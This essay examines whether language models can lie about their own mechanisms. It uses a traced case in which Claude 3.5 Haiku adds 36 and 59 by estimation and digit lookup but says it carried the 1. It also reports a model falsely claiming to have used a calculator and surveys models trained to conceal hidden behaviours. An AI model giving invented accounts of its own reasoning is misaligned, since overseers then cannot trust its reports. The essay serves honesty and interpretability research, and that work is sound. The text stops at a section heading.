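# Whether language models hold beliefs about their own mechanisms that could be misreported

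## A false account of an addition, and what would make it a lie

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People often ask these programs how they arrived at an answer. The reply, called a self-explanation, usually sounds reasonable but is not always true. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside a model, can sometimes compare a self-explanation with the steps that produced the answer, and they have found cases where the two disagree.

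A liar believes something other than what they say, so the model's false account of its addition is a lie only if the model believes it reached the answer another way. It is far from clear whether models hold beliefs of this kind, or what one would look like among the numbers inside a network.

The problem arises even when a model adds two-digit numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, then asked the model how it had done so. The team works at the AI company Anthropic, which released Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, in October 2024.

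### Two paths to 95

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To pick the next token, it runs all the text so far through a stack of layers to produce a prediction. Each run is called a forward pass, so a reply of twenty tokens takes twenty passes. During a pass, every layer computes long lists of numbers called activations, and anything the model computes on its way to a prediction has to be somewhere in them.

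Raw activations are hard to read, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, called a replacement model, to reproduce the workings of the first using about 30 million "features". Each feature responds to a narrow range of text, so a person can often label it. Features for addition are unusually easy to label because the team could run all ten thousand sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot which sums activated each feature. They then graphed which features feed into which others on a single prompt, "calc: 36+59=".

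The graph splits into two parallel paths. One path tracks approximate size. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other path tracks only last digits. The final 9 of 59 activates a feature for adding a number that ends in 9, which feeds a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which feeds a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The researchers call the 6-and-9 feature a lookup table because the model has memorised the result for that pair of digits, as most people have. The two paths then combine. A sum near 92 that ends in 5 is almost certainly 95, since the next candidate, 85, is seven away, and the model outputs 95.

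In school arithmetic, a pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get the 9 in the tens place. The traced circuit instead gets the 9 from the rough estimate, without carrying a 1.

A graph of a substitute network is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it with interventions, in which they change activations in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In the easiest example from the same paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the team replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". They tried something similar with the lookup table, using a prompt with no visible sum, a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960. The model predicts 1995 as the year. When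 the team swapped the 6-and-9 lookup for a 9-and-9 lookup, the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of 9 and 9 does.

### The model's account of the sum

In a short dialogue, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the sum in one word, received 95, and asked briefly how it had got that. The model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. To check whether the dialogue had led the model to add in a different way, one that did involve carrying, the team traced the computation back from the 95 in the dialogue. They found the same input, lookup and sum features as in the bare prompt.

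They comment that the model has a capability without "metacognitive" insight into it, and they trace this to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, written by people who carry digits when they add. It learned to do sums as training automatically adjusted its internal numbers to improve its predictions, and this process gave it no description of the method it was learning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for general readers, says more loosely that Claude "seems to be unaware" of the strategies it learned during training.

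The model may not have known how it had added 36 and 59, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The team observed a mismatch between the model's explanation and its circuit, and a model that knew its method and hid it would have produced the same mismatch. There are decent reasons to think the model didn't know. Imitation can explain the reply without assuming self-knowledge, and it is hard to see what a model would gain by concealing how it added two numbers. These reasons only make ignorance more plausible, since nobody measured the model's awareness.

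The team also didn't trace how the model produced its explanation. The graph runs back from the token "95", so it covers only the answer, and the sentence about carrying came from later forward passes. Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that a self-explanation comes from a further computation that starts from an answer already given, and that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever drove the answer. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations from the addition were in principle available when the model wrote that it had carried the 1. The graph doesn't show whether the model used them.

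### How far to trust the circuit

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. They also say that even in those cases, the graph captures a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, and the team had to patch the difference with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. It also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. The work covers one small model that is now two years old.

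Other models may add in other ways. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports results from probes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations from many sums, each with the right label, and then test it on sums it has not seen. On longer additions, such as three ten-digit numbers, the probes could read both the raw sum of a column and the carry from the column before. So it would be rash to conclude from one circuit that no language model has anything like a carried 1 inside it.

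Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information it finds, because information can sit in the activations unused. A process causally uses a piece of information if changing only that information changes what the process does, and testing this requires an intervention. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, applied both methods to carries in the open model Olmo 3. Dalton first trained probes to read the carry, then ran the much more demanding test of altering activations to see whether the answer would change as though the carry had flipped.

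Dalton is also sceptical of the addition circuits found so far. He calls Lindsey and colleagues' evidence for a definite algorithm only suggestive. He also complains that no one has found an internal representation of addition that researchers can alter so that the right digit changes, the carry updates to match, and the rest of the sum stays intact. Until someone does, he thinks it is doubtful whether the published circuits are what the models rely on or an incidental part of it.

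If some untraced part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation did carry a 1, then its account of itself was partly true. The interventions make it likely that the rough-size and last-digit paths are real, but they don't show that there are no others. The case that the self-explanation is false is good, but new evidence could overturn it.

### Lies, errors and confabulations

Whether the account is false doesn't settle whether it is a lie. Philosophers don't agree on a definition of lying, but they do have a default. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition, which is that someone lies when they tell another person something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. This definition doesn't require the statement to actually be false.

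Two examples from the same entry show how much the speaker's belief matters. George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The enemy has none, but George thinks it does, so he has not lied. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is with his cousins. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, so Ibbieta told the truth by accident, but on the traditional definition he still lied.

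Better tools for tracing the model's computation would therefore not be enough by themselves to show whether its account of the addition was a lie. Suppose researchers traced every step of the sum and found no carry. They would have shown that the model's account is false, which is as true of George's account as of a liar's. To call it a lie, they would need to know what the model believed about how it had added.

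Whether lying requires an intention to deceive is more contested. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers have recently argued that it does not. Researchers who study lying in AI systems also tend to leave this condition out. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute count any false statement that the model believes to be false as a lie, and they note that everyday usage typically also requires deceptive intent. Some philosophers weaken the belief condition too, for instance by requiring only that the speaker not believe the statement. But the standard definition requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, concludes that a model cannot lie if it does not in some sense believe anything.

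The same false statement can therefore have different causes in the speaker. Three pupils might each reach 95 without carrying, then tell the teacher that they carried the 1. Anna is lying, because she remembers estimating the total and fixing the last digit but reports the method she knows the teacher wants to hear about. Ben has done forty sums that morning, carried in most of them, and misremembers this one. He believes what he says, so he is making an honest error. Clara found 95 in her head and has no memory of her steps. When the teacher asks how she got it, she describes how such sums usually go, without meaning to mislead. She is confabulating, which means giving a plausible explanation without access to the real cause.

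Clara may come to believe her own story as she tells it, and then she is in honest error, as Ben is. Confabulation can also be honest error because the first term describes where an account comes from and the second describes the speaker's attitude to it. A language model might confabulate and believe the result, or confabulate without any belief about whether the result is true.

That last possibility has no easy human counterpart. Cooney and colleagues illustrate it with a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying, or it may now believe that the sky is green. It may also have learned a conditioned reflex that links certain questions to certain words, with no internal sense of asserting anything false. This matters in practice, because when the three researchers surveyed seven families of models that others had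 built with hidden behaviours to conceal, they found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Those models were at least trained to deny or hide something, whereas no one trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to misdescribe its arithmetic.

It is easy to choose labels for these conditions that go beyond the evidence. Elsewhere in their paper, Lindsey and colleagues ask the model for the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly. The model claims to have used a calculator, but it has none, and the graph contains no sign of a real calculation. They call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. For the addition, they describe the model as lacking insight. In both cases the evidence comes from comparing a circuit with the model's text. A circuit of that kind does not show whether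 the model had any regard for the truth, so the choice of label depends on assumptions about the model's attitude or knowledge.

### From a mechanism to a lie

Five claims about a model are easy to run together here:

1. A mechanism runs in the model and produces the answer.
2. The mechanism uses intermediate results, such as "the sum ends in 5".
3. Something in the model represents that this mechanism ran.
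4. That representation is a belief.
5. The belief contradicts what the model says.

A lie about the mechanism needs all five, and on the traditional definition an intention to deceive as well. In everyday talk, people move easily from the first claim on the list to the last. Eftekharizadeh makes a similar complaint, that the phrase "the model knows why it answered" covers claims of very different strength. Ibbieta adds that a liar's belief can be mistaken, so a model that wrongly believed it had guessed, and reported carrying, would lie even if it had in fact carried. But that model would still need some representation of its own processing, and the representation would have to be a belief.

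For 36+59, the graph and the interventions give good but incomplete evidence that a particular mechanism ran. They also support the claim that it used intermediate results. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" are steps on the way to 95, and swapping the lookup table in the journal citation shows that such a step affects the output.

The evidence shows only that the model has information about a number, such as "the sum ends in 5". "I got the last digit from a memorised pair" is information about the model, and having the first does not amount to having the second. Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature active in many contexts, including journal citations and a table of astronomical observations, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes must end at minute 45. These cases all involve adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and none of the texts is about how a language model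 adds. A pocket calculator also passes carries around its circuits whenever it adds, but few people would say it believes that it carried.

To represent that the mechanism ran, the model would need a state that tracks how it reached the sum as well as the sum itself. That state would have been different if the model had reached the same 95 by carrying. Nothing in the published graph is labeled as such a state, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. A record of the method would form during or after the addition and need not have helped produce the 95, in which case a graph that traces causes back from the 95 would miss it.

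*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's later study of self-knowledge in its models, makes the same distinction with a different example. Suppose researchers stimulate a model to make it more likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of this bias. The bias is an internal state, but a representation of that state would also have to register internally that there is a thought about love. The study makes this further representation one of its four criteria for introspective awareness, and acknowledges that its experiments give only indirect evidence of one. The addition study, which was not designed to look for such a representation, can hardly be said to have established one.

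Even if a language model kept a record of how it did an addition, that record would not by itself be a belief. Ordinary software logs which routine ran and when, and no one thinks those logs are beliefs. Whether the model's record would be more than a log depends on how the rest of the model uses it.

Finally, the model's belief would have to contradict its words at the time it wrote them. Cooney and colleagues require that a model know it is lying in the context where it lies, a stricter rule than in some earlier work, which counted a contrary belief held in any context. Claude 3.5 Haiku would therefore have had to believe, while writing about the carried 1, that it had estimated the total and looked up the last digit. It would also have had to mean its reply as a report. A pupil who is asked "how did you get that?" often takes it as a request to show the working, and the working in the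 model's reply is correct, since 6 and 9 make 15, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. Read as working, the reply justifies the answer and makes no claim about what happened inside the model. The first person and past tense suggest a report, but the model learned that wording from people describing their own sums.

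## What would make an internal state a belief about oneself

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers use "belief" to mean, roughly, the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case, whether or not they are thinking about it. Most adults, for example, believe they have heads. A belief about one's own computation would be the same attitude about a less usual subject. If Claude 3.5 Haiku takes it to be the case that it carried a one when adding, it believes it did.

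The hard part is explaining what it means to "take something to be the case." Philosophers have several theories, and what counts as evidence that a language model believes anything about how it does addition depends on which theory one accepts.

### Three theories of belief

Anna, the pupil who estimated the total but told her teacher that she had carried, believes that she estimated. Dispositionalists think this belief consists in her tendencies to speak, reason and act in certain ways. She would tell a friend that she estimated. If she learned that estimates are often off by ten, she would worry about her tens digit and, given time to check her work, would start there. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, and one's other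 beliefs, were true. This version is hard to apply to language models because it isn't clear that they want anything. Other dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, also count dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his view, something that behaves and reasons like a believer but experiences nothing is a borderline case of belief.

Interpretationists hold that Anna's beliefs are the ones an observer would attribute to her in the most successful account of everything she says and does. Daniel Dennett counts any system as a believer if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. He adds that this treatment must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, which is meant to exclude things like thermometers.

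Representationalists think Anna has an internal state with the content "I estimated", and that this state causes much of what she goes on to say and do. In Jerry Fodor's version, beliefs are states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and mostly behave as everyday psychology predicts. Unlike dispositionalists and interpretationists, representationalists can't stay neutral about what is in Anna's head.

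Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with software that stores observations and plans as text. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the residents and asked what they would like to do at it. Its goals and observations were English sentences in a file, and those sentences guided its behavior. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore conclude that it had beliefs and desires on nearly every theory they consider.

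Suppose an agent like this stored the sentence "I carried the one when I added up the bill" and later used it to decide which digit to recheck. By the same argument, that would be a belief about its own computation, though possibly a false one. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had no such file when Lindsey and colleagues questioned it, so any belief it had would have to be in its conversation or in the network itself. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes beliefs that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. "I add by carrying" could be a standing belief, but the model could only have formed the belief "I carried the one just now" during that conversation, because it is about a single event.

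### Whether there is a fact to find

An interpretationist might say that it is a mistake to look for a hidden belief. Donald Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. On this view, if we can make equally good sense of the model by taking it to believe that it added by carrying or by taking it to have no view about how it added, no further fact could decide between the two interpretations. There would then be no answer to whether its self-explanation was sincere, even with better instruments.

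How widely this reply applies depends on what evidence the interpreter may use. On Chalmers's reading, Davidson allowed only behaviour. David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a person, Karl, and asked how to get from those facts to what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers suggests a third version for AI, in which the interpreter starts from the computational facts, including the weights and activations. Davidson's interpreter can use a traced circuit only if it affects behaviour, but the other two interpreters can use it as evidence even if it doesn't.

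Even an interpreter with full access to a model's internals would have to distinguish the model's beliefs from its mechanisms. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would list an AI's beliefs, goals and similar states over time. He treats "mechanism logging", which would add the mechanisms responsible for each state, as an extension. For 36+59, the mechanism log might show that a memorised pair of digits supplied the 5 in 95, but only the thought log could record that the model judged this to be so.

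Interpreters usually assume that a speaker is right about most things, since otherwise they could not start interpreting. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this charity applies to obvious questions, such as whether there is a chair in the room. An interpreter would not start by assuming that a foreign speaker has true beliefs about monetary policy. When a person has just added two numbers on paper, the method they used is about as obvious to them as the chair. It's unclear whether a language model's method is obvious to the model. An interpreter who is charitable anyway will favour a reading that makes the model's reply true, and can find one by taking the model to have been showing the working for the sum.

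Some researchers doubt that the concept of belief applies to language models at all. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan as examples, and quote Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They think his argument confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans ended up tracking the truth about many things because it helped. Tracking the truth could also help language models with prediction, which is what training selects them for. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a live hypothesis, and they accept that if models turn out to have no suitable internal states, saying that they have beliefs would not be very useful.

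The sceptic has a stronger case when the belief is about the model's own workings. Representing the location of Paris would help a model predict text, but keeping track of how it adds would help little, because the people who wrote the training text were describing their own arithmetic.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues against another sceptical idea, that models are elaborate look-up tables that retrieve stored responses. He cites a small network that researchers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. When they retrained it on data with a quarter of the game tree missing, 99.98% of its moves on ordinary games were still legal. It is hard to see how a table of memorised games could do that. But Yetman argues only that models have representations, and stays neutral on whether any of them are beliefs.

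Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by noting that people who won't say a machine has beliefs are often willing to say it has "models" and "goals". In this looser sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature. The looser terms may be enough for many purposes in interpretability, but they don't settle whether a system can lie, since few people would say that a thermostat with a faulty display is lying.

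### Asking the model

The most direct behavioural test is to ask the model what it thinks when it has no reason to say anything else. *The MASK Benchmark* defines a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that the answer fits its answers to related questions. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known truth value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test gives the model an incentive to misstate the fact and records what it says. Separately, it asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, it adds two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent.

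Another language model then reads all the replies and identifies which value of the proposition each one commits to. A remark like "some people say" counts as no commitment. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the researchers record "no belief". If the neutral answers show a consistent belief and the statement made under pressure contradicts it, they record a lie. On 150 examples that the researchers also labelled by hand, the automatic labels matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

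The same procedure could be applied to the proposition "the model carried a one when it added 36 and 59". All the questions would have to branch from the transcript in which the model answered 95, because a new conversation would contain no addition to ask about. Three neutral questions would ask in different words whether the model carried. Indirect questions might ask whether it needed the ones digit before it could finish the tens, and whether it ever had a rough total in mind. The question that applies pressure might be a school's request for a note assuring parents that the model adds the way their children do.

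If the model consistently said in private that it had estimated, then told the parents that it had carried digits, the procedure would count this as a lie. Researchers wouldn't need to know how the model had actually added, because the honesty score compares the model's statement only with its belief.

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model a neutral question, and it replied that it carried the one. Under MASK's definition of belief, that reply is evidence of what the model believes. If its answers to further neutral questions agreed with the reply, the model would count as believing that it carried the one, and if they disagreed, it would count as having no belief. Either way, the reply could not be a lie. MASK's honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model with no beliefs about its own computation would get a perfect score for honesty about it.

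A model can also answer consistently without having a belief about the event in question. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers that its evaluators would judge to be true. One of their examples is a weather reporter that learns to answer questions about temperature and rainfall, and is then asked about sunshine, which its trainers never measured. Similarly, trainers usually can't see how a model adds numbers. Most people would accept "I carried the one" as an answer, and a model that had learned to give acceptable answers would repeat it however often it was asked.

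A tougher behavioural test checks whether the model accepts what follows from its answers. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. A model failed if it said yes to the first two questions and no to the third. Someone could test a model's claims about its own addition the same way, by asking whether it carried a one, whether carrying means finishing the ones column before the tens, and whether it finished the ones column first. But Ward and colleagues warn that question-answering gives only a narrow view of what a model believes. A model that knows how schools teach addition could also pass by reciting the method.

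### What it takes for activations to represent something

Researchers would have to look inside the network to find a belief that contradicts even the model's neutral answers. They need to know whether a pattern of activations represents anything before they ask whether it is a belief.

One old idea is that a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein connect this idea with probes. If a probe can recover a fact from a model's activations, the activations carry information about that fact. Their main example is the Othello network again, where probes read the board state with an error rate of 1.7%.

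A state can carry information about something without representing it. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Nobody uses the map to find out about ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria and shows how to test them with probes and interventions. Her first criterion is information. For a property Z and activations h, the information that h carries about Z is

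I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) measures the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations and H(Z | h) measures what remains afterwards. In practice, researchers test for this information with a probe.

The second criterion is that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers alter an activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. If the model then does its task worse, it was using the information. Leaving the rest unchanged is hard, because the same activations can carry information about several properties, and removing information about one may damage information about another.

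Harding's last criterion is misrepresentation, meaning that the activation must be able to be wrong. She imagines BERT, an early language model, judging the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state inside the model can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun.

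Yetman disputes this criterion. A map that gets everything wrong except the highways will serve a driver who stays on the highways, so a mostly incorrect representation can still lead to success. He may be right that a general theory of representation can do without the possibility of misrepresentation. But anyone who says that a model is honestly mistaken about its own method has to attribute to it a state that can be wrong about that method.

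### What it takes for a representation to be a belief

Harding's criteria apply to representations of any kind, so a state can meet them without being a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein focus on belief, looking for internal tags that mark sentences as true or false and that the model uses when generating text. Their four requirements are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

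Accuracy requires that the beliefs researchers decode from a model be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Attributing beliefs to a model is meant to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs would explain it poorly. Models can also have false beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers should first find a method that works on true ones.

Early attempts show why accuracy is not enough. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones, and the probes did very well. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Some training on other negated sentences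 didn't fix this. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original data but not in sentences containing the word "not".

Those probes failed badly on coherence. If a model believes a sentence, it should disbelieve the negation, and rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should not change the result. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the sentence is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent believer won't accept both. Coherence is not enough to show belief, though, because an internal state that tracks what most Westerners believe can be roughly coherent too.

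Uniformity means that the same way of decoding belief works across topics, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein want this mainly for practical reasons, since it would let researchers decode beliefs on topics where the researchers themselves don't know the answer. The evidence they had was mildly discouraging, because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that the pattern for truth could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

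The use requirement is that the model relies on the representation as a believer would. Suppose someone who wants to stay dry asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends the newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. However, a belief's effect on behaviour depends on other factors, such as whether the speaker is honest. True beliefs help both an honest speaker and a deceiver, but the two act on them differently.

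In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stephen Stich (1978) describes states in the human mind that carry information and affect behaviour but aren't beliefs. He calls them "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. For example, a fluent speaker can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, perhaps because their mind stores the relevant rule, but usually can't state the rule.

Stich thinks one difference is that beliefs combine freely with other beliefs. A linguist who believes a certain grammatical rule, and also believes that Chomsky is seriously mistaken if the rule holds, will probably conclude that he is. An ordinary speaker who merely has the rule stored won't draw that conclusion, even if they share the linguist's second belief. The stored rule leads to judgements about sentences and very little else.

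The other difference, for Stich, is that people can normally report their beliefs when they want to cooperate. He admits that something could block access to a belief, so a speaker might hold a belief and not report it. But testing access with questions requires care, because a question may create the belief it asks about. In an experiment Stich describes, men saw two photos of the same girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils, and found her more attractive in that one without being able to say why. A question about the pupils might have made them notice, but Stich thinks they would then have formed a new belief rather than reported one they already had. Asking a language model "Did you start from a rough estimate?" could also lead it to form a new belief.

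In a later piece, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Declan Smithies argues that free combination is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. In his view, a state is a belief because the person is disposed to judge its content consciously when they consider the question. If he is right, no experiment on inference could show that a model has beliefs unless the model is also conscious. Stich's idea is easier to test in a machine, and it fits software logs, which the rest of the program hardly uses.

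### Where self-knowledge strains the tests

All of these tests are harder to run when the belief is about the model's own computation. To measure accuracy, researchers can collect thousands of sentences about cities and label them from an atlas. No such reference exists for how a model did each of its sums. Tracing one sum takes expert work and, as with 36+59, can leave open whether another path also contributed.

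A second problem follows from Harding's formula. If the model adds every pair of numbers in the same way, there is no uncertainty about the method, so H(Z) is zero and no activation can contain information about it. If the model carried digits on half its sums and estimated the rest, there would be one bit of uncertainty about the method, but if it carried on only one sum in a hundred, there would be only about 0.08 bits for a probe to find. Researchers would therefore need a model that uses more than one method, or need to force it to switch, perhaps by disabling one of its paths.

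Researchers would also have to avoid the mistake that the negated sentences exposed. If they trained a probe to detect "I carried" on some sums that require a carry and some that don't, the probe could succeed just by detecting that the ones digits total at least ten, which is a fact about the numbers. A fair test would need runs on the same numbers, some in which the model carried and some in which it didn't.

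If a model represents truth in the same way across subjects, researchers might be able to test its beliefs about itself without labelled examples of such beliefs. They could train a truth probe on statements about cities and chemistry, then use it to check whether the model represents "I carried the one" as true. The result would be convincing only if the probe had already worked on many subjects it wasn't trained on, and even then, statements about oneself may differ more from the training statements than anything else in the tests.

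Another question is what a model would use a belief about its own method for. It doesn't need one to get a sum right. The belief would help it explain the sum, but it could also do that by repeating what people say. A better candidate is deciding when to double-check. Someone who carries is most likely to be off by ten when there is a carry to forget, as in 36+59. Someone who estimates can also be off by ten on 31+58, which has no carry. So a model that believed it had estimated should be inclined to double-check both sums, and one that believed it had carried should be more inclined to check the first. Experience could teach a model which sums it gets wrong without teaching it why, so researchers would still have to change the supposed belief and see whether the model's double-checking changed with it.

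### Three contents compared

The table applies the tests to one content about the numbers, "the sum ends in 5", and to two about the model. The first row uses the MASK procedure, the last uses Stich's idea of free combination, and the rows between them use the criteria of Harding and of Herrmann and Levinstein. Harding's information criterion and accuracy share a row because both start from what a probe can recover.

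| Test | "The sum ends in 5" | "I carried the one" | "I combined an estimate with a looked-up last digit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | For: the model gives the same last digit each time and agrees that the sum is odd. Against: its answers vary. | For: it says each time that it carried, and that it needed the ones before the tens. Against: it says it carried but had the tens first. | For: it describes both steps without a hint. Against: it mentions them only when the question does. |
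| Accuracy and information | For: a probe reads the last digit of new sums. Against: the probe fails on new sums. | For: a probe separates runs with and without carrying on the same numbers. Against: it detects only that the digits call for a carry. | For: a probe separates runs that used this method from runs that didn't, on the same numbers. Against: it detects only the rough total and the last digit. |
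| Coherence | For: the model tags "ends in 5" as true and "is even" as false. Against: it tags both as true. | For: it tags "I carried" and "I did not carry" oppositely. Against: it tags both the same way. | For: if it tags the whole as true, it tags "I estimated" as true. Against: it accepts the whole and rejects a part. |
| Uniformity | For: a truth probe trained on other subjects works on last digits. Against: digits need a probe of their own. | For: the same probe gives a stable reading here and tracks known cases of carrying. Against: the reading depends on the wording. | For: the same probe gives a stable reading here and tracks known uses of the method. Against: it works only on sentences about the world. |
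| Use | For: changing the 5 to an 8 changes the answer to match. Against: the answer stays the same. | For: changing the state alters the explanation and the choice of sums to recheck, while the answer stays at 95. Against: only the answer changes, or nothing does. | For: changing the state makes the model less wary of sums without a carry, while the answer stays at 95. Against: only the answer changes, or nothing does. |
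| Misrepresentation | For: the state can stand for 5 when the sum ends in 6, and mislead the model. Against: no such case is possible. | For: the state can occur when the model did not carry. Against: the state is simply the carrying step. | For: the state can occur when the model used another method. Against: the state is simply the two paths at work. |
| Free combination | For: given a new rule about numbers ending in 5, the model applies it. Against: the state affects only the written digit. | For: given a new rule for anyone who carried, the model applies it to itself. Against: the state affects only the sum. | For: on learning that estimates can miss by ten, the model doubts its tens digit. Against: the state affects only the sum. |

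The lookup feature that researchers can find at work when the model adds 36 and 59 is not a belief that the model looked up the last digit, because it fails the test in the row on misrepresentation. The feature is part of the lookup, so whenever it is active, the lookup is under way, and it can't misrepresent whether the lookup is happening. It can still misrepresent the numbers, for instance if researchers switch it on when the digits are not 6 and 9. A belief that the model looked up the digit would have to be a separate state that could also occur when the model had reached the 5 by some other route.

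## The view that there is no belief to misreport

The simplest view is that language models have no separate beliefs about their own mechanisms. If so, Claude 3.5 Haiku never represented how it had added 36 and 59, and its false account was a confabulation like Clara's, not a lie.

### Two lessons from the same text

The case for this view starts with two kinds of learning that Lindsey and colleagues pointed to. During pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the answers to sums, which strengthens any circuit that gets the digits right, even if it barely resembles school arithmetic. The model also learns to predict people's explanations of sums, which strengthens whatever reproduces those explanations, whether or not they match how the model itself adds.

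If training had instead produced a model that does carry digits when it adds, that model would have read the same explanations and learned to give the same account. The account would then be true, but only by luck, because a model can give it without representing its own method.

The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues for this view at length. A model that predicts other people's text needs to understand people well but has little need to understand itself. The word "I" in that text almost never refers to the model. In the essay's example, a Reddit user asks what others see when they look inward. The right continuation depends on the user who replies, so even a model that could inspect itself would have no reason to include its findings.

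The training text also can't contain a true description of the circuits the model is about to form. Later models may well have been trained on descriptions of earlier models' circuits, including the one for adding 36 and 59, but a model that repeated those descriptions would be reciting its training text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives a similar example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned to in training, without inspecting anything.

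How well a language model performs a task can differ from how well it explains the task, even when the subject is outside the model. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models optimise compiled programs and tune the settings of learning algorithms while explaining their choices. In the task where the models could observe little, their actions succeeded more often than their explanations held up, by 31 percentage points. The gap was about as large in the other direction in the task where they could observe a lot.

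Finally, by the time a model explains itself, the question and the answer are both in the text it can read. Anyone who learned addition at school could see "36+59" and "95" and write the same account that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, applied explicit rules and had a built-in explanation system that could answer a doctor's "why?" by looking up the rules it had used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats self-explaining language models as successors to MYCIN, but nobody built a system like that into them.

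### What later tokens can read

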